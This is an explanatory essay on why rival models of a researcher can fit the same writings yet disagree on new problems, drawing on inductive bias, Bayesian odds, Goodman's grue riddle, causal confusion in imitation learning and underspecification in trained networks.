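# Models of a researcher that fit the same writings and disagree on new problems

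## How can two models of a researcher fit the same writings and disagree on a new problem?

A person-model is any rule or program that gives, for each problem, the probability of each answer a particular person might give. Most people who build one today give the person's writings to a large language model, a program that has learned to predict text from a vast amount of it. Checking the result against those writings is fairly easy. Problems the person never faced are harder, because two person-models can reproduce the old answers equally well and give opposite answers to a new question. This is an instance of what philosophers call the problem of induction, since any set of observations is compatible with many general rules, and the observations alone do not determine which rule is right for new cases.

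Interest in modelling researchers comes largely from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting directions than people to work on them. A good enough model of a researcher would apply that person's judgment to more problems than they could ever study. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a version of this plan, in which a model predicts the results of humans doing safety research. In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, johnswentworth summarizes the argument that simulated researchers should do no worse than the real ones would have done, and may run faster. Extra labour alone is now a weak reason to model researchers, though, because AI systems already do alignment research without imitating anyone. In *Automated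 Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, although the comparison favoured the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But benchmarks could score all ten failures. The remaining reason to model a particular researcher is to apply that person's values and methods to questions where no benchmark settles who is right.

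On such questions, it matters a lot which person one models. *Work Agents* (2026), a review of AI systems for professional work, separates professional competence, which concerns the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, which concerns whose judgment a system represents. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten alignment researchers score 135 AI-written research proposals, with four researchers scoring each one. Before any discussion, their preferences between proposals agreed 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Some of this was noise, since in 17% of the disagreements someone had misread the text. Another 23% came from different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. A model of a researcher would have to capture those last two causes, which a list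 of verdicts doesn't show directly.

### Corpus, fit and unseen problems

The corpus is everything a person wrote that is available for building a model of them, and its size varies widely. Turchin, in *Sideloading* (2024), modelled himself from a file of facts about his life, some 300,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a memory file of about 800,000 tokens, mostly diaries from the previous fifteen years. *DeepConnect* (2026) presents a system that helps researchers from different disciplines start working together. Its simulation of a possible collaborator is also a person-model, though it draws only on a name, a list of fields and the abstracts of that person's publications. The language model GPT-5.1 receives this bundle of text, $\mathcal{C}$, and gives a reply $R$ to a question $Q$ with probability $P(R \mid Q, \mathcal{C})$.

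The definition doesn't require a person-model to work internally the way the person does. An emulation of someone's brain would count, and *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay in favour of building such emulations, expects one to carry over to new tasks because the same brain would be doing them. That reason doesn't apply to a program that has only learned to match a person's output. The essay's own plan is to learn the emulation from behaviour, with the help of brain recordings, and it depends mostly on having a good theory of how imitation learners generalise.

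Fit is how probable a person-model makes the corpus. Statisticians call the same quantity the likelihood. For a corpus $C$ of problems $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and a person-model $m$ that treats each answer separately,

$$P(C \mid m) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid x_i, m).$$

Two models fit equally well when this product comes out the same for both.

An unseen problem is one that differs from everything in the corpus in a way that matters to the answer. Machine-learning researchers also call it off-distribution. This definition is unavoidably awkward, because we often don't know which differences matter to a researcher. A proposal on a new topic doesn't count as unseen if the topic doesn't affect the researcher's answer, and whether it does is often what we want to find out. Rival models are person-models that fit the corpus equally well and disagree on at least one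 unseen problem.

### Forty verdicts

In this invented example, a researcher approves or rejects 40 proposals for alignment research, and these verdicts are the whole corpus. A proposal may have any of four features: a proof, a large-scale test, an explanation of the mechanism behind its method, and a well-known author. That makes $2^4 = 16$ possible combinations. Every proposal in the corpus has either both a proof and an explanation of the mechanism or neither, while test and author vary freely, so only 8 of the 16 combinations occur, five times each. The researcher approves the 20 proposals that have both a proof and an explanation of the mechanism, and rejects the 20 that have neither.

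A yes/no rule assigns "approve" or "reject" to each of the 16 combinations, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible rules. The 40 verdicts fix the rule's answer for 8 combinations and leave the other 8 free, so $2^8 = 256$ rules match all the verdicts. For any unseen combination, such as a proposal with a proof, no mechanism, a large test and an unknown author, 128 of these rules approve and 128 reject, because each rule that approves it can be paired with one that rejects it and agrees on every other combination. A majority vote among the 256 rules therefore ties on every unseen combination.

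Vidal states the general result in *Unbiased Learner*, a university lecture slide: a learner that admits every possible rule cannot generalise beyond the examples it has seen, so it would need to see every case to learn the concept. In the example, learning the answer for one of the eight missing combinations leaves 128 rules, which split 64 to 64 on each of the other seven.

Most of the 256 rules are implausible as descriptions of anyone's taste, but excluding them does not remove the disagreement. One of them, for example, approves a proof without a mechanism only when the author is unknown and there is no large test, and approves a mechanism without a proof only when the author is famous. Excluding grue-like rivals, which agree with an ordinary model up to an arbitrary boundary such as a date and then depart from it, does not remove the disagreement either. Only four rules approve a proposal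 exactly when it has one particular feature. The large-test rule and the known-author rule each get 20 of the 40 verdicts wrong. The other two, "has a proof" and "explains the mechanism", get all 40 right, but they disagree whenever a proposal has one feature without the other, as in all 8 unseen combinations.

These two alternatives are equally ordinary and plausible. A person who looks at ways to combine two features will soon think of two others, "has both" and "has at least one".

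| The proposal has | Combinations | Verdicts in the corpus | "Has a proof" | "Explains the mechanism" | "Has both" | "Has at least one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| proof and mechanism | 4 | 20 approvals | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| neither | 4 | 20 rejections | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| proof, no mechanism | 4 | none | approve | reject | reject | approve |
| mechanism, no proof | 4 | none | reject | approve | reject | approve |

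All four columns match the corpus perfectly, but each describes a different researcher. One prefers theory, one wants to understand why things work, one is strict and one is generous.

### Something other than the data has to choose

The rules fit the data equally well, so a learner needs something other than fit to choose between them. Whatever it uses is called its inductive bias. The term goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Mitchell concluded that a learner needs some such basis to predict anything new. Bias in this sense is not a fault. Keeping only the one-feature rules was an inductive bias, and it cut 256 candidates to two.

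Mitchell also listed possible sources of a useful bias. A preference for simplicity can't decide between the two surviving rules, because each mentions exactly one feature. Knowledge about the source of the data could help. For example, if the researcher trained as a mathematician, one might lean towards "has a proof". Analogy with earlier generalisations could help too, if other researchers in the same group have shown a clear liking for mechanisms. But these are guesses about the researcher that don't come from the 40 verdicts, and two sensible people could easily make different ones.

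A bias can also leave a learner worse off than having none. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out that there is always at least one rule that matches the data but is wrong about every new case, and relying on that rule is arguably as bad as making no generalisation, or worse. That rule need not be exotic. In the example, if the researcher really goes by proofs, "explains the mechanism", the only other rule on the shortlist, gets all eight unseen combinations wrong. Tossing a coin for each would get about four right.

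### The odds between two rivals

Real people are not perfectly consistent, so suppose the researcher follows their rule 95% of the time and goes against it 5% of the time. Rules now give probabilities, and an inductive bias can take the form of probabilities as well. In that form it is a prior: the probability one gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood, and for two person-models $m_1$ and $m_2$ it is simplest as a statement about odds:

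$$\frac{P(m_1 \mid C)}{P(m_2 \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid m_1)}{P(C \mid m_2)} \times \frac{P(m_1)}{P(m_2)}.$$

The odds between the two rules after seeing the corpus equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the corpus's probabilities under the two rules. Under "has a proof", each of the 40 verdicts has probability 0.95, so the corpus has probability $0.95^{40}$, about 0.13. It has the same probability under "explains the mechanism", so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Lapses don't affect the ratio, because they lower both probabilities equally. If the researcher had gone against both rules in two of the 40 verdicts, the probability under each rule would drop to $0.95^{38} \times 0.05^{2}$, roughly 0.0004.

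The 40 verdicts are still overwhelming evidence on several questions. For example, the large-test rule matches only 20 of them, so the corpus favors "has a proof" over that rule by $19^{20}$ to 1, which is more than $10^{25}$. But the verdicts provide no evidence for choosing between proof and mechanism.

A single verdict on a proposal that has a proof but no mechanism helps distinguish the two models. Approval has probability 0.95 under "has a proof" and 0.05 under "explains the mechanism", so it shifts the odds 19 to 1 towards "has a proof". A person who started at even odds is now 95% confident in "has a proof", while a person who started at 19 to 1 in favour of "explains the mechanism" is now at even odds and will want a second verdict. A rejection would shift the odds by the same factor in the other direction. Another 400 verdicts on proposals with both features or neither would leave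 the odds unchanged, because the two models give each of those verdicts the same probability.

The prior also affects what we can infer from that one verdict about the other combinations. If only two rules are possible, a verdict on one combination is evidence about all eight, because it favors one rule over the other and each rule covers all eight. If all 256 rules have equal prior probability, the same verdict makes it 95% likely that the researcher's rule approves that one combination, but leaves the other seven at even odds.

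Two models can fit a list of verdicts equally well, but they will almost never fit real prose exactly equally well. The difference in fit is little help in comparing their judgment, because fit counts every word. Suppose two models of a researcher would give opposite verdicts on new proposals, and one is slightly better at the researcher's turns of phrase, giving each word a probability 1% higher on average. Over 100,000 words, the ratio of the two fits is $1.01^{100{,}000}$, or about $10^{432}$. A verdict that bears on the disagreement changes that ratio by a factor of only 19. The model that better predicts the phrasing would therefore fit far better, for reasons unrelated to how the researcher judges proposals. Comparing the models' judgment requires holding style fixed first, and then they are tied or nearly tied again.

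Turchin rated a model of himself at 70% for facts about his life, 20% for style and personality, and near zero for new ideas of value. These are his own estimates, made in 2024 with language models that are long out of date, so the levels probably do not mean much now. The gap between them is still a reason not to assume that a model that fits well in one way also fits well in another.

### Why a good score on held-out pages guarantees nothing here

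The standard check in machine learning is to hide part of the data, build the model from the rest, and score it on the hidden part. For the invented researcher, one might hide 10 of the 40 verdicts. This would expose a program that had merely memorised the other 30 verdicts by proposal title, because it would get about half of the hidden ten right.

The rules "has a proof" and "explains the mechanism" both get all ten held-out proposals right, because each of the ten, like the 30 before them, has both features or neither. A held-out score estimates how well a model will do on further cases from the same source, and its statistical guarantee covers only those cases. An unseen problem by definition differs from everything in the corpus, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. On a proposal that has a proof but doesn't explain the mechanism, one rule will match the researcher 95% of the time and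 the other 5%, despite their identical held-out scores.

Choosing the hidden part more carefully would not fix the test, because the two reasons lead to the same judgment on all 40 proposals. With a real corpus, hiding the latest writings or everything on one topic is better than hiding pages at random, since later pages may contain something the earlier ones lack. But this works only if the hidden part includes a case where the two reasons lead to different judgments.

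*Work Agents* proposes a more careful test of a digital twin, a program meant to represent one person's judgment across new situations. The test would give the twin and a personalised assistant that knows only the person's preferences the same held-out cases, in which the person makes or assesses a decision from comparable information. If the assistant does as well as the twin, the twin has probably not captured much that is characteristic of the person. This comparison is useful, but it can't distinguish between rival models such as the two rules above, because both would match the researcher on every comparable case and would outperform the assistant by the same margin, if at all.

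If each of the 40 proposals had both a proof and a mechanism or neither, the wrong rule may do little harm, because later proposals will probably seldom have one without the other. If 7% of proposals in the field had only one of the two, a run of 40 with no such case would happen only about one time in twenty. So the corpus is decent evidence that such proposals were rare, at least among those that reached this researcher. If they make up, say, 5% of later proposals, the wrong rule will still match the researcher about 90% of the time.

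That is reassuring for anyone who wants more verdicts like the old ones, but people who want a person-model of a researcher mostly want something else. As johnswentworth says, the whole point of asking for a researcher's future write-ups is to see useful things that nobody has figured out yet, and those are far from existing writing. The mix of cases also changes as a field changes. For example, once programs can write proofs that nobody knows how to explain, proposals with a proof and no mechanism are no longer rare.

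### Reasons that always came together, topics that never came up

In the constructed example, rival models arise because two reasons always occurred together. A real corpus also has gaps where the person never wrote about a topic. A modeller will notice a missing topic much more easily than two reasons that always occur together.

Engineers know that a program trained to imitate people can mistake an effect for a cause when the two occur together. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a program that learns to drive by copying a human driver. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program that sees the whole image can reach a low training error by treating the light as the reason to brake. A program trained with the dashboard masked cannot use the light. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls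 the first program's error causal misidentification and reports it in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings. The paper also reports that access to more information can make an imitator perform worse, and that the error can be corrected by intervening, either by letting the program act in its environment or by querying the expert.

Adding a researcher's emails and calendar to a corpus of their papers can help a model fit their past decisions without helping it predict new ones. Suppose the researcher writes "let's talk next week" to the author of every proposal they have decided to approve. A model of the researcher that relies on this phrase will predict the old verdicts very well, but it won't help with a proposal the researcher hasn't yet written to anyone about.

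More data does not solve the problem either. *Causal Machine Learning* also covers a systematic study of robots that learn what people want from pairwise preferences, in which a person says which of two attempts is better. Across three tasks, the robots still confused the true reasons for people's preferences with features that accompanied them, even after many comparisons. The robots needed fewer examples when people gave demonstrations intended to teach, but every method of collecting preferences remained prone to the confusion.

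Research judgment shows signs of the same problem. Baig and colleagues gave language models examples of researchers' earlier preferences and asked for a short justification with each new prediction. The examples helped some models and not others, and the justifications often relied on simple heuristics, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher prefers. That heuristic may well fit the examples, but a researcher who has approved three proposals about reading a network's internal workings may like that technique, or may like the careful controls that all three happened to have. The study's disagreements over importance, tractability and novelty are ambiguous in the same way. If a researcher has only praised work that was strong on all three and only criticised work that was weak on all three, those judgments don't show how much weight the researcher gives each one.

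Researchers also explain their verdicts. If the invented researcher had once written "I would approve this for the proof alone", the two rules would no longer fit equally well, even without the missing verdict. Explanations are probably the best evidence in a real corpus for choosing between such rules. But they have the same limit as verdicts, because people explain the cases in front of them. A reviewer who sees a proposal with both a proof and an explained mechanism will naturally praise both, and has no reason to consider which would have been enough. A researcher who writes about hypothetical cases ("even without the proof, I would have...") leaves a much more useful corpus than one who writes ten times as many reviews.

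Predicting a researcher's view on a topic they never wrote about takes a different sort of guess. If they wrote only about how to test models, their verdict on a treaty about AI development does not depend on which of two familiar reasons guided them. A modeller has to assume that some attitude carries over between the subjects, and there may be several candidates, such as general caution, distrust of institutions or a preference for things that can be measured. johnswentworth describes the dilemma using himself as the example. If he becomes an old researcher who repeats the same things for decades, a language model can predict his posts from 2050 without extrapolating far from his present ones, but nobody needs those posts. If he says something new, the model has to extrapolate much further.

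*DeepConnect* configures its simulated researcher to ground its output only in the publication record and to acknowledge topics outside the researcher's documented expertise. This caution seems right for its purpose, which is to let somebody rehearse questions before a first meeting. It would not suit a person-model built to answer new problems, because it would leave those problems unanswered. It also does not help in the case of proof and mechanism. A proposal with a proof and no explained mechanism is within the invented researcher's expertise, on a subject they have judged forty times, so a check for unfamiliar topics would let it through and the model would return whichever answer its inductive bias happened to favour.

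## What does Goodman's riddle show about a person's writings?

The forty verdicts left eight combinations of features unseen, which left room for rival models. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason to think that no corpus, however large, would rule out every rival. He published it in 1946, and its best-known version, in the book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), concerns the colour of emeralds. The difficulty is the same whether one has examined ten emeralds or ten million.

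### From Hume's problem to Goodman's

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, asked what reason anyone has to expect past patterns to continue. *Again With the Grue!* (Roberts, 2014) explains why the question is hard. Logic can't provide a reason, since a pattern can break without contradiction. Experience can't provide one either. Expecting patterns to continue has worked well so far, but that is itself a past pattern, and treating it as a reason assumes that it will continue.

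Goodman thought that nobody could answer Hume's problem of induction and that nobody needed to. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, quotes Goodman's comparison of induction with deduction. We justify a deductive argument by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and we justify the rules by showing that they agree with the arguments we already accept. Goodman admitted that this looks circular but called the circle virtuous, and he thought we justify induction the same way.

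Instances don't always support a generalisation, so a rule of induction can't simply say that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives two cases. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in this room who is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men in this room are third sons. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so the form can't be what makes the first one good.

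Someone who accepts Hume's argument and simply trusts past patterns to continue still has Goodman's problem. Anyone's observations contain indefinitely many patterns, as Roberts says, and they can't all continue, so we still have to work out which ones to expect to continue.

### Grue

Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented word, *grue*. For a chosen future time $t$, an object is grue if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue.

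Every emerald examined so far was green and was examined before $t$, so every one was also grue. A gemologist with a notebook of 1,000 green emeralds could replace "green" with "grue" on every line, and each line would still be true. If we follow the rule that instances support a generalisation, the notebook supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But for the first emerald examined after $t$, "all emeralds are green" predicts green and "all emeralds are grue" predicts blue. The same substitution works with any colour and any date, so the rule supports every prediction about that emerald's colour equally and is useless for choosing among them.

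No stone changes colour under this definition. If all emeralds are grue, the ones still in the ground at $t$ were blue all along. (Emeralds are green by definition, as Roberts points out, but philosophers overlook this for the sake of tradition.)

Goodman argues that whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a language treats as basic. This is his reply to the objection that "grue" is rigged because its definition mentions a date and "green" needs none. An object is *bleen* if someone examines it before $t$ and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need a date to define "green" but not "grue", because in their terms a thing is green if someone examines it before $t$ and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

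Norton (2004) argues that this symmetry is the only new part of the riddle. People already knew that a pattern can continue in several ways, and Jevons gave examples in 1874 of number patterns that hold for a while and then fail. The symmetry is a much greater threat to induction, because any merit of "green" that we can state in our vocabulary has an exactly matching merit of "grue" in the other vocabulary. If that is right, a speaker of the other language could turn any reason for a rule of induction to prefer green emeralds into a matching reason to prefer grue ones.

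In *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Dorst (2014) recounts an exchange between Goodman and two critics, Barker and Achinstein. The critics argued that a painter can show what green looks like with one pigment but needs two to show grue. Goodman answered that black and white cross-hatching could stand for grue in a single picture. That convention is odd, but anyone who rejects it for being odd is appealing to custom, and might as well have done so from the start.

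### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution is that only some terms are *projectible*, meaning that we may properly extend them from examined cases to unexamined ones. The projectible terms are those with a long history of such use, which he called *entrenchment*. People have made many predictions with "green" and almost none with "grue".

Entrenchment works as a tiebreaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hypothesis is projectible if it has positive instances, no counterexamples and some cases still to come, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden by a better-entrenched one. "All emeralds are grue" has positive instances and no counterexamples, but it is overridden by the better-entrenched "all emeralds are green".

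The usual complaint is that this describes our habits without giving a reason to trust them. Goodman would probably have replied that agreement with accepted practice is the only justification there is. That may satisfy someone who wants to codify how people reason, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to predict the colour of the next emerald and wants to know why our habits should have any bearing on it.

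Dorst adds two objections that are harder to dismiss. The first applies the riddle to Goodman's own solution. A hypothesis is *protoprojectible* if it is projectible until 2020 and unprojectible afterwards. When Dorst was writing, "well-entrenched hypotheses are projectible" and "well-entrenched hypotheses are protoprojectible" fit the past evidence equally well. Anyone who chose the first because "projectible" is the better-entrenched word was assuming what was in dispute. 2020 has passed, but the example works just as well with a later date. Dorst doesn't think the objection seriously damages Goodman's position.

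His other objection is more fundamental. Entrenchment belongs to classes of things, and only indirectly to words, so to measure it we have to know which class earlier speakers picked out when they said "green". Every leaf and emerald they pointed to was also grue, so the record of past use fits speakers who were talking about grue things just as well as speakers who were talking about green ones. This problem is close to Saul Kripke's puzzle about what determines the rule a person is following.

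Other philosophers have tried to solve the riddle by appealing to simplicity, to properties that are natural in some deeper sense, or to theories of learning. Scorzato writes in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s New Riddle of induction* that no attempt in seventy years has won wide acceptance, and that many philosophers doubt that a solution is possible.

### A researcher who demands a mechanism until 2027

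Goodman's riddle applies to a person with little change. Suppose a researcher's reviews and essays span thirty years and end in 2026, and in them the researcher never accepts a result without evidence of the mechanism behind it. One person-model, "always", predicts that the researcher will ask for a mechanism on every problem. A grue-like rival, "until 2027", predicts the same for problems that arose before 1 January 2027. For later problems, it predicts that the researcher will ask for a large-scale test and ignore mechanisms.

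Every problem in the corpus arose before 2027, and on each one, every possible answer is as probable under one model as under the other. A model's fit is the product of the probabilities it gives to the answers in the corpus, so the ratio between the two models' fits is 1, whether the corpus has one page or ten thousand.

No page the researcher wrote before 2027 can decide between the "always" and "until 2027" models, because the page is equally probable under both. This is true of a verdict, and of an explanation from 2019 such as "I ask for mechanisms because large tests have fooled me before". It is true even of a promise such as "I will ask for a mechanism in 2030 as I do today", since the models differ only on whether the researcher later keeps it. The promise does count against a third model, in which the researcher was already planning the switch in 2026 and would probably have let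 it show.

People who make such promises usually keep them, which is a good reason to believe this one. But the modeller knows this about people in general, not from the researcher's writings. The generalization also has a grue-like rival, which is that people keep their word only until 2027.

The symmetry in Goodman's riddle also carries over. We can define a *mest* as evidence of a mechanism if the problem arose before 2027, and a large-scale test otherwise. A *techanism* is a large-scale test if the problem arose before 2027, and evidence of a mechanism otherwise. The rule for "until 2027" then becomes "ask for a mest". The ordinary model now has to mention a date, because it asks for a mest before 2027 and a techanism from then on. A modeller who rejects the rival only because it contains a date is therefore relying on a choice of vocabulary.

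### Why almost nobody would worry about 2027

Hardly anyone would take "until 2027" seriously, and they would be right not to. Norton explains that the symmetry between "green" and "grue" holds only in contrived settings, such as a world with almost no facts besides the colours of emeralds. In ordinary life, other facts distinguish the two, and a sensible account of induction can use them. The crude method of extending any pattern whatever into the future does fail.

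For the researcher such facts are easy to find. A reader can tell whether a proposal explains a mechanism by reading it, but has to look up when the problem arose to tell whether it contains a mest. Large tests fooled this researcher because of how tests work, and that doesn't change on New Year's Day. These facts come from knowing what research and people are like, not from the thirty years of writing alone. A modeller who had only the corpus and treated every pattern in it alike would have no grounds for choosing between the models that fit it.

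The good track record of ordinary "always" models of people doesn't favour them over "until 2027" models, because all their successes came before 2027, when both kinds of model would have made the same predictions. Goodman gave a similar answer to a suggestion by the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought natural selection might have tuned our sense of similarity to the classes that matter in nature. As Dorst reports it, Goodman replied that green and grue have been equally useful up to now, so selection could not have favoured one over the other.

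In practice this matters little, because people think rules like "until 2027" are very unlikely to begin with. One modeller might give a probability of one in a thousand to the rule that the researcher asks for a mechanism only until 2027, while another gives it one in a million, and both give the rest to the rule that the researcher always asks. The corpus fits both rules equally well, so it can't narrow the thousandfold difference between the modellers. Yet both are at least 99.9% confident that the researcher will still ask for a mechanism in 2027. A learning program will favour "always" this strongly only if its design or training makes it do so.

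### When good sense is undecided

The rules "has a proof" and "explains the mechanism" also fit the researcher's writings equally well, but here priors don't settle which rule is right. A modeller who gives more weight to the researcher's mathematical training may put the odds at 4 to 1 for the proof rule, while one who gives more weight to the colleagues' taste for mechanisms may put them at 4 to 1 for the mechanism rule, and neither has made a mistake.

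Goodman's theory has a category for this kind of conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called a hypothesis *nonprojectible* if it and a conflicting hypothesis both have instances, no counterexamples and cases still to come, and nothing overrides either. "Proof" and "mechanism" have both long been common in discussions of research, so entrenchment doesn't clearly favor either. One could still count past uses and choose the older word, but a word's age in English is no evidence of this person's taste. It would make more sense to count how often the researcher relies on each idea. Their writings can help with that, though a mathematician who takes proofs for granted may hardly ever mention them.

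Frank Jackson's 1975 proposal shows more exactly how natural rivals differ from grue-like ones. On Dorst's account, Jackson looks for features that all the examined cases happen to share, such as having been examined before $t$. If we know that the cases would not have fitted the hypothesis without that feature, we shouldn't extend the hypothesis to unexamined cases. This rules out the grue hypothesis, because the same emeralds would still have been green, and so not grue, if we had first examined them after $t$.

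The same question rules out "until 2027". The problems all arose before 2027, but if one had come up in 2028, the researcher would presumably still have asked for a mechanism, and so not for a mest. We can't answer Jackson's question for the mechanism rule, because all twenty approved proposals that explained a mechanism also contained a proof, and we don't know whether the researcher would have approved them without it. The rival models exist because we don't know this. Jackson's test works only where we already have the relevant knowledge, so it disqualifies neither rule.

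A determined defender of grue can resist Jackson too. Dorst notes that we judge what would have happened by imagining the situation most similar to the actual one, and a grue-speaker would judge similarity differently. This is a fair point about the foundations of induction, but it doesn't help the two modellers above, who share all our ordinary ideas of similarity and still can't agree.

### People change their minds, and emeralds don't

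One objection to treating a time-bound model of a person as perverse is that researchers, unlike emeralds that keep their colour, do change at particular times. They lose faith in methods, move to other fields or read a paper that changes how they think.

Even outside psychology, a grue-like hypothesis is sometimes the better one. Suppose someone examines maple leaves from May to August and finds them all green. "Always green" and "green before October and red afterwards" fit these observations equally well, but anyone who has seen an autumn will prefer the second. Dorst's discussion of Jackson's condition allows for this, since a grue-like hypothesis may be projectible where colour plausibly depends on the time of observation.

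In the model above, what the researcher asks for depends on when the problem dates from, so a problem from 2020 still gets a demand for a mechanism when the researcher returns to it in 2030. In another model, the researcher changes their mind in 2027 and afterwards asks for a large test whatever the age of the problem. The first model describes a very strange person, but people change their minds all the time. Jackson's question can't rule out the second model, because we can't say what the researcher would have asked for in 2028 without already knowing whether they change their mind. Dorst finds the same gap for emeralds. Jackson's question can't rule out a version of grue on which the stones themselves turn blue at midnight, unless we know on other grounds that they won't, and with emeralds we do.

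A change of mind in 2027 in particular is still unlikely, but a change at some point is not. If the researcher has a 3% chance each year of giving up the demand for mechanisms, the chance that they will have given it up at least once within ten years is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%. The corpus is evidence about that yearly rate. A person with a 3% yearly chance of changing would go thirty years without a change about 40% of the time, and a person with a 15% chance would do so less than 1% of the time. Thirty steady years are therefore good evidence against a researcher who changes their mind often, but no evidence against one who was certain to hold firm until 2027 and then switch.

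Most real changes of principle also have causes, and a model can give the cause instead of a date. In one model, this researcher asked for mechanisms because the tests of the past thirty years were too small to trust. In another, they did so because they think a result nobody can explain isn't yet knowledge, however well tested. The two models agree on everything the researcher writes while tests stay small, and disagree once very large tests become cheap. The point where they start to disagree looks like a date, but it isn't arbitrary, so the models are natural rivals. A modeller who rejected every time-bound model as grue-like would reject the first of these along with the one that includes "until 2027".

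Sometimes a researcher's writings show that their standards changed. If the researcher asked for proofs until 2012 and for mechanisms since, no fixed standard fits all the writings, and the modeller has to decide how much the older ones still count. A modeller who includes them will see that the researcher has already abandoned one principle, and should be less sure that the current one will last until 2030 than a modeller who uses only the later writings, which show no change.

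## Do trained networks diverge after fitting the same data?

The rival models so far came from written lists, such as the rules that match forty verdicts. A learning program returns only one model each time it runs. If it always returned the same one, the other candidates would matter less in practice, although that model could still be wrong about the person. To test whether training gives the same model every time, researchers train the same kind of neural network on the same data many times and compare the results on unfamiliar cases. (A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step until the outputs match the examples.) Few of these experiments involve modelling a person, but they show how often the outcome of ordinary training depends on chance.

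### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define the problem for a whole training *pipeline*, meaning everything that turns data into a finished model: the type of network, the training method and the settings. They measure a model $f$ by its average error on fresh cases from the same source as the training data,

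$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where $P$ is the source, $X$ is a case, $Y$ is its correct answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for answering $f(X)$ instead of $Y$. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models that all have about the same low $R_P$. This causes trouble when those models behave differently on cases from another source.

Underspecification depends on the whole pipeline, not just the data. The forty verdicts leave open whether the invented researcher cares about proofs or mechanisms, whatever program one uses. A program that broke ties alphabetically would always choose "explains the mechanism" over "has a proof". That pipeline wouldn't be underspecified, but its choice would have nothing to do with the researcher.

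Underspecification differs from overfitting because a held-out test exposes an overfitted model, such as the earlier program that memorised verdicts by title, but the models that an underspecified pipeline returns all pass the test.

Underspecification also differs from an ordinary mismatch between training and use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink may reflect things the doctors knew that the photographs don't show. In that case, the best possible score on those photographs requires using the ink, and every well-trained copy would learn to rely on it. In an underspecified pipeline, a model that relies on the right features would score just as well as the others, so nothing in the pipeline favors it.

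D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, an invented disease with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 4$ grows at 0.25 a day at first, and so does one with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 20$. But the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first disease and about 53% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early case counts and found that the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting program started. Some forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks orders of magnitude apart.

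### Image classifiers and copies of BERT

To test larger pipelines, they trained each one repeatedly, changing only something that shouldn't matter, usually the random seed. The seed is the starting number for a computer's random-number generator, and it typically determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. They checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores and then gave them stress tests, which are sets of cases designed to show what a model relies on.

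One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time. On ordinary held-out photographs the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on pixelated ones.

The copies also disagreed more on unfamiliar photographs. Two copies gave different labels to about 25% of ordinary photographs of 113 kinds of object, and to 51% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because the copies were right about only 26% of the unusual photographs, and models that are often wrong have more ways to disagree. But the copies' accuracy on those photographs also varied more than random errors would explain.

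For the language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, from scratch. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The stress test measured whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds. The models that relied most on the gender stereotype were hardly better at rating sentence similarity, so the task didn't require it.

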